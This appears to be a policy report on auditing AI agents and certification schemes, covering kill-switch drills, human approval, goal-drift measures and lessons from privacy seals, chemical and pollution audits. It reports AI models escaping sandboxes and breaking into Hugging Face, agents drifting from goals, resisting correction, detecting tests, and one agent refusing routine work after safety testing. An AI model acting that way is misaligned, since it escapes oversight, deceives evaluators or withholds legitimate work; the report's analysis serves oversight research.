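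The auditors would still have to agree on when to start timing. Suppose the water company's agent begins overdosing at 2:00, an alarm sounds at 2:40, an engineer decides to stop the agent at 3:10, and it stops 35 seconds later. An auditor who counts from the decision would easily pass the company, while one who counts from the alarm would record more than 30 minutes and fail it. Neither would measure the full 70 minutes of overdosing.

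Measuring the time from the decision to use the switch is a reasonable way to test it, but the Annex would then need a separate control on how quickly a company notices trouble and acts on it. Axios reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. A faster switch would not have helped during those weeks, because nobody had decided to use it.

"Full stop" also needs a definition. Halting a model's output does not necessarily halt code it has already started on someone else's machine, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. At the treatment works, stopping the agent might leave a valve open, and stopping the pumps might cut off the town's water. The company would need an employee ready to take over by hand, and a good drill would include that person.

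One successful drill proves little about reliability. If the switch fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, ten drills will all succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). An auditor would need 59 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. That is feasible if each drill takes a minute, but less so if each one interrupts the water supply.

The auditor can also check what happens when the stopping system breaks. OpenAI built Control Room so that model output stops if Control Room goes down, and an auditor could confirm this by switching Control Room off in a controlled test.

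Some decisions to stop depend on judgement, which a timed drill can't measure. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Someone had to decide that the escape was serious enough to justify a pause. A company could pass every sixty-second drill and still have managers who would never make that decision.

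### Human approval that nobody can skip

The water company's agent needs an engineer's approval for changes above 5%. The auditor would see this rule in the software and a log of each approval with the engineer's name and the time. Testers could also send the dosing system large changes without an approval and confirm that it rejects them.

The Cloud Security Alliance wants auditors to verify that such controls "cannot be bypassed". Testing alone cannot prove this. If testers try 500 times to bypass a control and fail every time, the result is useful evidence, but another attempt might still succeed. One auditor might accept that result, while another might want to read the software's code. The Annex could settle this by specifying a minimum amount of testing and limiting the claim to what that testing can show.

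The auditors could also disagree about what counts as approval. An engineer who receives 400 requests in an eight-hour shift has at most 72 seconds for each. The log would contain 400 named approvals and no skipped steps, so an auditor who checks only for a name would pass it, but the engineer may have stopped reading the requests partway through the shift. Colorado's rule on human review of loan decisions is aimed at the same problem.

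A better test would be to include some requests that an engineer should refuse among the normal ones, with a safeguard so that none of them takes effect. If the engineers refuse 19 of 20, the approval step works, but if they refuse only three, it is mostly a formality. This gives the auditor a number and measures attention directly, though it would not show whether the engineers could spot a subtler error in the agent's reasoning.

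### Automatic suspension on "goal drift"

Goal drift means that an agent gradually moves away from the goal it was given. To audit the draft's last requirement, an auditor would need a way to measure drift and a threshold for suspension. There appears to be no accepted general measure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a study of AI agents, concludes that understanding of drift and its causes in recent models "remains limited".

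Researchers can measure drift in simulations that they design for the purpose. *Technical Report* (2025) tested goal drift in language-model agents by having them trade stocks, some of which served the assigned goal and others a competing goal. An agent was scored as drifting through action if it bought stocks that served the competing goal, or saved its money when it should have invested in those that served the assigned one. In the experiments where an agent first had to pursue a temporary goal, it was scored as drifting through inaction if it later failed to sell the stocks it had bought for that goal.

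A simple score of this kind would be the share of money an agent spends on the wrong stocks. An agent that spends $300 out of $1,000 on them scores 30%. Anyone with the trading records would get the same score, because the researchers decided in advance which stocks were wrong.

Nobody has sorted the water company's decisions like that. If the agent lowers the chlorine dose, it may be putting cost ahead of safety, or it may be responding to cleaner river water. Suppose the agent made 200 changes last month and the company must suspend it if more than 10% show drift. One auditor counts every change that saved money without making the water safer and finds 30 (15%). Another counts only the changes that broke a written safety target and finds four (2%). Both methods are defensible, but the company fails the first audit and passes the second.

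The auditors could agree on a measure of drift and still miss the problem, because drift is a change from a starting point. If an agent learned in training to optimise only for cost, and has behaved that way since its first day at the treatment works, it has not drifted. A monitor that compares this month's behaviour with last month's would give it a perfect score.

An agent's drift can also depend on what it has read. *Inherited Goal Drift* tested agents that were told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent agents mostly kept to the goal, even under pressure to abandon it. But when given records of weaker agents drifting, they often drifted too and failed to correct themselves. An agent might therefore pass an audit that starts with an empty history and behave differently after taking over a weaker agent's work.

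Auditors can't safely substitute an easier test of how well a model follows the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions take priority, either. The same paper reports that this was a poor predictor of whether a model would resist drift. It also warns that agents that strongly resist drift may be harder to correct, which would make them more dangerous if the original goal was wrong. A low drift score is therefore reassuring only if the agent also accepts new instructions from the right people.

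False alarms are another difficulty. If the water company's monitor checks the agent 1,000 times a day and wrongly detects drift in 0.1% of checks, it will suspend the agent about once a day. The company would soon raise the threshold to keep the works running, and an auditor would have no agreed standard for judging whether the new threshold was too high.

### Should auditors stick to what they can test?

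The Cloud Security Alliance argues that many existing controls are too abstract to validate, too static to capture what a running system does, and too narrow to handle failures that spread. It proposes focusing on "what you can actually test in real environments". The evidence would include logs from running systems, adversarial test results and incident drills.

A promise to stop an AI agent within sixty seconds is easier to audit than a promise to "maintain meaningful human oversight," which a company can hardly fail to meet. A company that misses the sixty-second limit knows what to fix. Buyers and legislators can also copy a precise control into a contract or a law.

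Better science could take a long time to arrive. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on priorities for AI safety research, still lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research topic. Companies are already giving agents real work, and a tested off switch is worth having even if nobody can measure the agent's goals.

But auditors will probably favour what they can measure. CSA has in effect said that it will, and its second phase is about making controls testable. At that stage, the experts may drop a control that is hard to test, or reword it until it passes. For example, they could replace "suspend the agent if its goals drift" with "have a documented process for monitoring goal drift". Any two auditors would agree on the result, because both could look for the document. But the requirement would then be about paperwork, and a company could meet it with a monitor that doesn't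 work.

The expert group could reduce this danger by scoring the importance of each risk before anyone asks whether it is testable. It could then publish the risks that scored highly but have no adequate test. CSA's final report would be a natural place for that list, and researchers could use the list to see which tests auditors need most.

Controls that are easy to test can also reward the wrong behaviour. Reavis reports that after repeated adversarial safety tests, one of CSA's agents persistently refused to post to a community platform, a job it had done routinely for weeks. An agent that refuses to do anything will stay within its limits and never need approval, so it could pass most of the draft's requirements. Auditors should check that an agent still does its job. Reavis adds that CSA has found a significant gap between how agents behave in controlled tests and in sustained real use,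 which is a good reason to take some of the evidence from real use.

A safety case might suit goal drift better than a control does. In a safety case, the developer gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, and a reviewer looks for weak steps. The water company's supplier could combine training records, tests and months of supervised use, none of which would settle the question alone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

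One problem with safety cases is that the developer writes the argument and knows far more about the model than the reviewer does. Another is that two reviewers are more likely to disagree about a long argument than about a timed measurement. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

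CSA can use its 2027 pilot assessments to measure how much auditors disagree. It could send two teams separately to the same laboratory to assess the same controls, then compare their findings before the teams talk to each other. If both teams pass the off switch but reach opposite conclusions about goal drift, CSA should keep the drift control off the pass/fail list until there is a better way to measure drift.

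## Do certificates track what they certify?

AI certificates are too new for anyone to know whether certified systems cause less harm. Certificates for websites, chemical companies and information security are older, and researchers have checked some of them against the certified companies' behavior.

### Who wants a badge most?

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a private body that certified their privacy practices. A seal like this should reassure a shopper only if

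P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site),

which means that good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on about half a million of the most popular websites. His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited sites, signed up at each one with a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware.

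Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Shoppers should therefore have been slightly more worried about a site if it had the seal. The gap remained when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

The likely reason is that weak applicants gain most from a badge. A well-known shop's customers already trust it, while a site that plans to sell its customers' email addresses can use a badge to gain their trust. TRUSTe did little to keep such sites out. It relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and revoked only two certificates in ten years. Between January 2003 and Edelman's study, it received 3,416 complaints, none of which led it to require a member to change anything. It also charged members up to $7,999 a year, so each refusal or withdrawal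 cost it a fee.

In response to an early version of Edelman's study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting the study, since a bad site can improve enough to pass and still be worse than average.

The study has two weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor measured things that TRUSTe's seal did not cover. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep the seal. Shoppers were therefore partly misled by their own idea of what "trust" meant, and buyers who see "AI safety" on a certificate could be misled in the same way.

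BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, did better. It required each site to belong to its local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine was slow to check sites, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

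TRUSTe's members also became less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites on its list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006. (The 5.4% figure covers only members among the most popular sites.) Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. But it fits his explanation that reputable founding members gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites then paid to use.

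### Joining without changing

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar problem. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

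The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much. A company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to file with the US government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business.

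Dirtier firms were more likely to join the programme. Members then cut their emissions no faster than non-members, and in some of the calculations more slowly. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that reported only its members' progress could have made the programme look successful.

King and Lenox looked only at toxic emissions, so members may have done better on accidents or workers' safety. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Still, the study was large, and the programme gave companies much the same freedom to set their own targets as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

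King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's safety body, which was backed by a government regulator. That body twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and impartial evaluation, often by third parties.

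An outside assessment also has limits. In September 2013, the American retailer Target was certified as meeting the payment-card industry's security standard. About two months later, attackers got into its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took some 40 million card numbers. Target's monitoring software raised alarms, but staff did not act in time. An assessor could have confirmed that the software was installed without learning how staff would respond to its alarms.

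One breach does not show that the standard is useless, because nobody knows how many attacks it prevented at other companies. But its defenders can't answer every breach by saying the company must have stopped complying beforehand, because then no breach could count against the certificate.

### Do companies with ISO/IEC 27001 have fewer breaches?

There appears to be no sound study of whether companies certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, suffer fewer breaches than similar uncertified companies. Such a study would probably be the best guide to what AI certificates will achieve, because ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, has the same structure.

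Researchers have mostly studied the financial effects of certification instead. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen describe the results as mixed in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*. Two small studies, of 32 and 25 companies, found that certification did not raise share prices, but *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value*, which covers 111 announcements, reports a significant rise. Another study, of 143 companies listed in the United States, linked certification to higher profits and productivity.

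These are real benefits for a company that, as Özmen and colleagues report, may have spent more than €50,000 and up to 18 months getting certified, but they are poor evidence of better security. A certificate can win contracts, and investors will pay more for a company with more contracts even if its security is no better.

The evidence on breaches is much weaker. PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* comes from a firm that sells certification, and the claim in its title would be unsurprising even if certification had no effect on breaches. Suppose 2% of the companies that could suffer a large breach are certified, and a list contains 20 such breaches. If certification had no effect, the chance that the list includes no certified company would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

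In a student thesis, Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches and identified access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas most relevant to preventing them. This is useful for deciding which controls to audit first, and the finding about suppliers fits the Target breach. But because the sample includes only breaches, it cannot show how often certified companies avoid them. Researchers would need to follow matched companies with and without certificates for several years and count the breaches in each group, and insurers probably have the records to do this.

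### Auditors who need the client's business

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the regulator's help, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

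Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor, but the rules for auditors looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence.

Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 to conduct. At those prices, some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

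The experiment covered 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned the auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' fees depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

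Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The changes cut false passes by 80%, to roughly 6% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than from finding better auditors.

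Average pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This is the clearest case here of an audit improving what it was supposed to measure.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories could still pick their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would get more work, whatever the re-checks found. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

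Even infrequent re-checks could be a serious threat. An auditor who faked five reports, each with an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, would have a 67% chance of at least one re-check (1 − 0.8⁵).

Gujarat's auditors already had official approval when they filed the false reports. Accreditation, including the rules that ISO/IEC 42006 sets for AI certifiers, can keep out incompetent firms, but it does less to stop competent firms that have a financial reason not to audit properly.

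### What is established about the Delve case?

In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other evidence of compliance, of faking much of that evidence. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the startup wrote auditors' conclusions and that audit firms simply approved them. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group's members were former customers working from a leaked spreadsheet, and they claimed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, with the same grammatical errors.

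Delve disputes this and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several clients, including Lovable, which makes an AI coding tool, said they were moving to competitors. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post from another compliance vendor, says that the startup investor Y Combinator asked Delve to leave its programme in early April. That request doesn't settle the dispute, because Delve also faced a separate accusation of selling another company's software as its own.

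The accusations, the denial and the departures are public, but the fabrication remains an allegation. Templates could explain why two reports describe a test in the same words, but not why they give identical findings about companies with different systems. Checking the allegation requires comparing the reports with the evidence behind them.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) already has other accountants review the work of firms that write SOC 2 reports. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) requires such a review once every three years. A firm that issues 400 reports a year would issue 1,200 between reviews, and a reviewer who read only one of them might see nothing wrong, because finding copied text requires comparing at least two reports.

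New AICPA guidance for peer reviewers addresses this question for SOC 2 reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* links the guidance to the growing volume of SOC 2 work. According to the compliance firm CertPro, reviewers should look at several reports from any firm that produces many, and check how the firm uses templates and automated tools.

### A remedy for each failure

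| Failure | Remedy | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak companies seek out an easy badge | Check practices before certifying, and publish refusals and withdrawals | BBBOnLine's stricter checks went with fewer bad sites, in a small sample |
| The auditor lacks the skill to do the work | Accreditation by a national body that watches some audits | Sensible, but official approval did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest |
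| The company picks a lenient auditor | Random assignment from an approved list | Part of the Gujarat package |
| The auditor depends on the client for its fee | A fixed fee from a pool that all the audited companies pay into | Part of the Gujarat package, where research funds filled the pool |
| The auditor invents or skips tests | A second team repeats a random sample without warning | Part of the Gujarat package |
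| The auditor reuses old conclusions | A reviewer compares several of its reports | The AICPA's guidance, too recent to have results |
| The company has the right paperwork but the harm continues | Measure results as well as procedures | Responsible Care set no emissions targets, and its members improved no faster than others |

AI certification already uses some safeguards against unreliable audits. UKAS watched certifiers at work before accrediting them for ISO/IEC 42001, and AIUC-1 requires tests of the AI agent itself. None of the main AI schemes assigns auditors at random or pays them from a shared pool. For that to change, the companies being audited would have to agree to give up their choice of auditor, or a government or large customer would have to require it.

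### Who is independent enough for the White House accord?

The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors or evaluators by the end of 2026. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* (*Fortune*, 6 November) that the accord has a serious gap because it does not define who is qualified to do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

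Desai gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls, then agrees to a narrow assessment of them and issues a favourable report. Customers could mistake that report for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' work. Desai also argues that an assessment needs both people who understand how models behave and people who know how to audit controls, and that skill in one does not qualify anyone for the other.

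Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and stricter qualifications would probably exclude some of its competitors. Desai also praises a new offering from the AICPA and AIUC that combines SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification. Schellman audits against AIUC-1, so it has an interest in that offering too.

There is a good argument against letting a firm grade controls it helped to design, whoever makes it. But the proposed measures would still let each developer choose and pay its own assessor. Gujarat set qualification requirements for auditors and limited how long they could keep a client, and they still gave factory owners the reports they wanted.

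The six companies could instead pay fixed fees into a common fund and let an outside body assign assessors at random. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms were available, because few organisations can examine the most capable models, and some of them may already work for one of the six. But even a random draw from three acceptable firms would stop a developer from dropping an assessor over an unwelcome report.

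### What should carry over to AI?

Companies choose and pay their auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, just as factories did in Gujarat. The same conflict of interest should arise, because it does not depend on what the auditor is measuring. But Gujarat's 29% rate of false passes is not a reliable estimate for these certificates. Audits there sold for less than they cost to do properly, and the regulator barely read them. A large certification firm has a valuable reputation to protect, and its corporate customers are more likely to read its reports.

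Edelman's finding is most relevant to badges that are easy to get, such as those based on a company's own answers. The first companies on the STAR for AI registry included reputable ones such as Anthropic and Microsoft, but that is weak evidence of who will join later, since TRUSTe's first members also looked excellent. A bank's security staff should be harder to fool than a shopper glancing at a seal, provided they check the registry entry.

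Responsible Care also resembles self-assessment more than it resembles ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which at least involves outside auditors. Research on ISO/IEC 27001 should have shown by now how much such auditors help.

Re-checks could work better for AI than for pollution in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that was tested, while the smoke an auditor measured is gone by the time the engineers arrive. Suppose the first team reports that an agent invents answers to 0.5% of questions, and a second team puts the same questions to the same version and finds 3%. A model can answer the same question differently each time, but over several thousand questions that variation probably wouldn't account for such a large gap.

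Re-checking works only for behaviour that appears in tests. Factories in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could have run their filters just for the day, which is one reason the re-checks were unannounced. An unannounced re-check of an AI company would not help if the model itself detected the test and behaved differently, because the original auditors and the re-checkers could then get the same reassuring result.

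The engineers in Gujarat had a fixed list of pollutants with legal limits, but AI auditors also have to work out what to measure. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, point out that in less than a year ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and then gained the ability to handle images. An audit standard written for the first version would have missed much of what the later ones could do. They also warn that a published test can leak into a model's training data, so the model does well on the test without being any safer.

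Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board to keep audit standards up to date. Unlike an industry association, it would not belong to the companies being audited. Nobody has tried such a board for AI, so their case rests on comparisons with aviation, nuclear power, medicines and accounting. The board could keep the tests current, but someone would still have to decide who picks and pays the auditors.

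The hardest part of the Gujarat study to reproduce for AI may be the regulator, which could fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity. Its files recorded 4,269 actions against the factories in the study between 2008 and 2011, ranging from warning letters to disconnection orders. These powers are probably why more honest audits led to less pollution. An AI developer that fails a voluntary audit may lose a certificate and perhaps some customers. If the customers don't mind, better auditing will make the report more accurate without changing the model.

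## Does security-led standard-setting crowd out alignment work?

An AI company that spends heavily on security certificates may have less money, or less reason, to find out whether its models pursue aims nobody intended. Crowding out of this kind occurs when effort or trust given to one form of assurance reduces what another gets. It could happen in four ways: security work could use up budgets and staff time, buyers could read too much into a certificate, the law could protect companies that follow security standards, and the word "safety" could come to mean security.

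No study appears to measure any of these for AI, so the evidence is indirect. Neglect is also easy to mistake for crowding out. A company may do little alignment testing because its customers have never asked for it, and it might do no more even if there were no security standards.

### Budgets and staff time

Suppose Millrace, the 40-person seller of AI loan software, spends $70,000 a year on audits that its bank requires. The audits have crowded out alignment work if Millrace would otherwise have spent that money on testing whether its agent misleads loan officers. But a small software firm would more likely have spent it on a salesperson or a new feature.

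Large AI developers have different people for security compliance and alignment research, and someone who collects evidence for auditors can't easily switch to studying whether models hide their aims. But the two kinds of work compete for resources such as computing time, the engineers who build test environments and the last few weeks before a release. Any crowding out inside the laboratories probably comes from this competition.

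For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a June 2025 University of Oxford paper, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. One said that large technology companies pay people to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. This is good evidence of unequal influence, but it does not show that standards work takes anyone away from alignment research. Interviewees also described OpenAI and several other advanced developers as largely absent from the formal standards bodies, so work in those bodies is unlikely to have taken much of these developers' staff time.

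The burden may fall instead on alignment researchers who try to take part. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the standards-making process. Researchers who join have less time for research, but if none join, security specialists and corporate staff will write the standards.

Money for outside testing is also short. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the present arrangements unsustainable. But a shortage doesn't show that security work took the money, and at least one security association, the Cloud Security Alliance, has a grant from a funder of AI safety work for its annex on catastrophic risk. Whether that grant added to alignment work or replaced a grant to a research group depends on what the funder would otherwise have done with the money.

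Researchers could measure this channel by studying the effect of Microsoft's supplier rules, which added requirements for AI suppliers in September 2024. They would compare those suppliers with similar companies that do not sell to Microsoft, before and after the change. Suppose the suppliers' compliance work rises from 100 to 400 hours a year, while the time they spend testing how their AI behaves falls from 200 hours to 150. At the other companies, compliance stays at 100 hours and testing rises from 200 to 220. The suppliers would then be doing 70 fewer hours of testing than they probably would have done without the rules (220 − 150), so about 23% of the 300 extra compliance hours would have replaced testing. Few companies would share their timesheets, but job advertisements could serve as a rough substitute.

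### What buyers read into a certificate

A certificate can also crowd out alignment work by changing what a buyer believes. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI agent and thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a serious alignment fault, such as misreporting its own work. On that estimate, of 1,000 such agents, 100 would be faulty and 900 sound.

A security audit that doesn't look for a given fault should pass faulty and sound agents at the same rate. If 100 of 1,000 agents are faulty and the audit passes 60% of each group, it certifies 60 faulty agents and 540 sound ones. The chance that a certified agent is faulty is still 10%.

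Suppose the hospital wrongly thinks that sound agents are three times as likely as faulty ones to pass the audit, with pass rates of, say, 60% and 20%. It would then expect 540 sound agents and 20 faulty ones to be certified, and would put the chance that a certified agent is faulty at 20 / 560, or about 3.6%.

In general, if sound agents are *r* times as likely as faulty ones to get a certificate, the chance that a certified agent is faulty is

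0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*r*).

| How likely sound agents are to be certified, compared with faulty ones | Chance that a certified agent is faulty |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 14.3% |
| Equally likely | 10% |
| 1.2 times as likely | 8.5% |
| Three times as likely | 3.6% |

The value of *r* for AI certificates is unknown. It could be a little above 1, because a company careful enough to pass a security audit may also train its models carefully. It could be below 1 if companies with something to hide are more eager to get certified, as seems to have happened with TRUSTe's privacy seal.

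The hospital's mistake matters if it changes what the hospital buys. Suppose an outside test costs $20,000 and would reliably find the fault in time to prevent a $400,000 loss. If the chance of a fault is 10%, the test is worth $40,000 on average and the hospital should pay for it. But if the hospital thinks the chance is 3.6%, the test seems to be worth only about $14,000, so the hospital skips it. The security certificate has then crowded out an alignment test, even though the supplier moved no money between the two.

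People do misread certificates. Italian officials called a supplier's own answers a "certificato", and the name of a credential such as Trusted AI Safety Expert could lead to a similar mistake. Promoters can make such mistakes more likely. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private oversight of AI, promises companies a "gold standard" seal in its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. The seal would signal that a company has met a heightened standard of care "to make their products safe", and a buyer could easily think it covers every kind of fault.

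Even supporters of private standards see the danger. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) warn that a standard written too early can give "only the illusion of safety or security". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says badly designed outside assessments could miss the most serious risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

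This is the most plausible of the four channels because it requires only an ordinary misunderstanding by a busy buyer. The size of its effect is still a guess. A bank with its own security team, for example, may know what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers and give it no weight on other questions.

An experiment could settle much of this fairly cheaply. Researchers would show several hundred purchasing officers the same description of an AI agent. One randomly chosen group would see no certificate, another a security certificate, and a third the certificate with a sentence explaining that the auditor did not test whether the agent deceives its operators. Everyone would then estimate the chance of such deception and say whether they would pay for a test. If the second group gave lower estimates than the first, the certificate would be misleading buyers. The third group's answers would show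 whether the added sentence corrects the mistake.

### Legal protection

A law can weaken a company's reason to test for alignment faults if it protects the company for following a standard that doesn't cover them. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of facing a $10 million claim because its model misled people, an expected cost of $200,000. A $60,000 testing programme would halve that chance and save $100,000 on average, so the developer has a financial reason to run it. If a security certificate protected the developer from the claim, the tests would save it nothing in damages. But if the developer had to run the tests to get the protection, it would have more reason to run them than before.

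The effect depends on which claims the law blocks and what a company must do to qualify for protection. The safe harbours that American states have passed or considered mostly concern discrimination and intentional misconduct, and Colorado's was dropped before it took effect. They do not block most claims about misaligned AI.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a much broader protection for developers that private overseers have certified. It would cover claims for harm that users cause by misusing a model, but not claims over a model that escapes from its developer's test environment and defrauds people. A developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose the protection. Ball lists research on alignment and control among the things good oversight might encourage.

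Disputes would still arise over cases in between. If a bank uses a loan agent as instructed and the agent misleads its staff, nobody has misused it, so the developer should remain liable. But the developer could argue that the bank misused the agent by giving it too much freedom, and its lawyers would have strong reason to describe an alignment fault as a customer's error.

Legislators have also become less willing than Ball to protect certified companies from liability. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given these companies some protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). By July 2026, that protection no longer appeared in the list of the bill's provisions in *SB 813* (2026), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The governor signed the bill in September. Connecticut has begun a pilot in which the state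 can approve up to five private overseers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

Legal protection is therefore a weak channel now, though it could become a strong one if a law gave broad immunity in return for a security certificate. The Connecticut pilot would be a good place to look for the effect. Careful companies may be the first to volunteer, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms would be misleading. If more companies apply than the overseers can handle, the state could choose among them by lottery, and researchers could compare how much the selected and rejected companies spend on alignment testing.

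### What does "safety" mean now?

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. In June the US Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Neither government's examples included models that deceive their developers.

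Two governments made these decisions, not the Cloud Security Alliance or ISACA, and their reasons were at least partly political, so the decisions don't prove that security has pushed alignment aside. The British government wanted to make clear that the institute would not work on bias or free speech. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as relief from regulation for innovators.

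The names are also a poor guide to the work. In July 2025, five months after it became a security institute, the British body and several partners announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. CAISI could also become more important if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require private verifiers to monitor the most powerful models and report to CAISI at least twice a year, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports it. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

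Security bodies use the word "safety" more freely than these governments do. An employer who wants someone to test models for hidden aims could advertise for an AI safety expert and hire a person with a Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate who has barely studied the subject.

Legal definitions probably matter more than names, because auditors have to follow them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2026 draft of SB 813 defined a covered audit as an audit or assessment of "an AI system or model". The signed law instead refers to internal controls, processes or systems, Xinhua reports. This wording is closer to what security auditors already do, and an auditor might satisfy it without testing a model. The difference may be smaller in practice, since StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*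 (2026) describes the specially designated verifiers as assessing AI systems and models.

The June draft also included a seven-member commission to set the standards for these audits. One seat was for an academic with experience of AI safety research and another for the president of the state's accountancy board. An alignment researcher on such a commission could be outvoted but could at least object to a definition.

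Researchers could test whether vocabulary affects the work by collecting grant announcements, tenders and job advertisements from 2023 onwards and having two people independently record what "safety" means in each. They could then check whether organisations that began using the word to mean security later funded less alignment work. Researchers can't infer the effect from the renamings alone, because both institutes received new instructions along with their new names.

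### What security bodies bring to alignment

Security bodies may also help alignment work. Alignment researchers have some tests for misbehaving models but few ways to make an ordinary company run them. The Cloud Security Alliance has a public registry with thousands of assessments, audit firms that know its controls, and buyers who already ask for its questionnaire.

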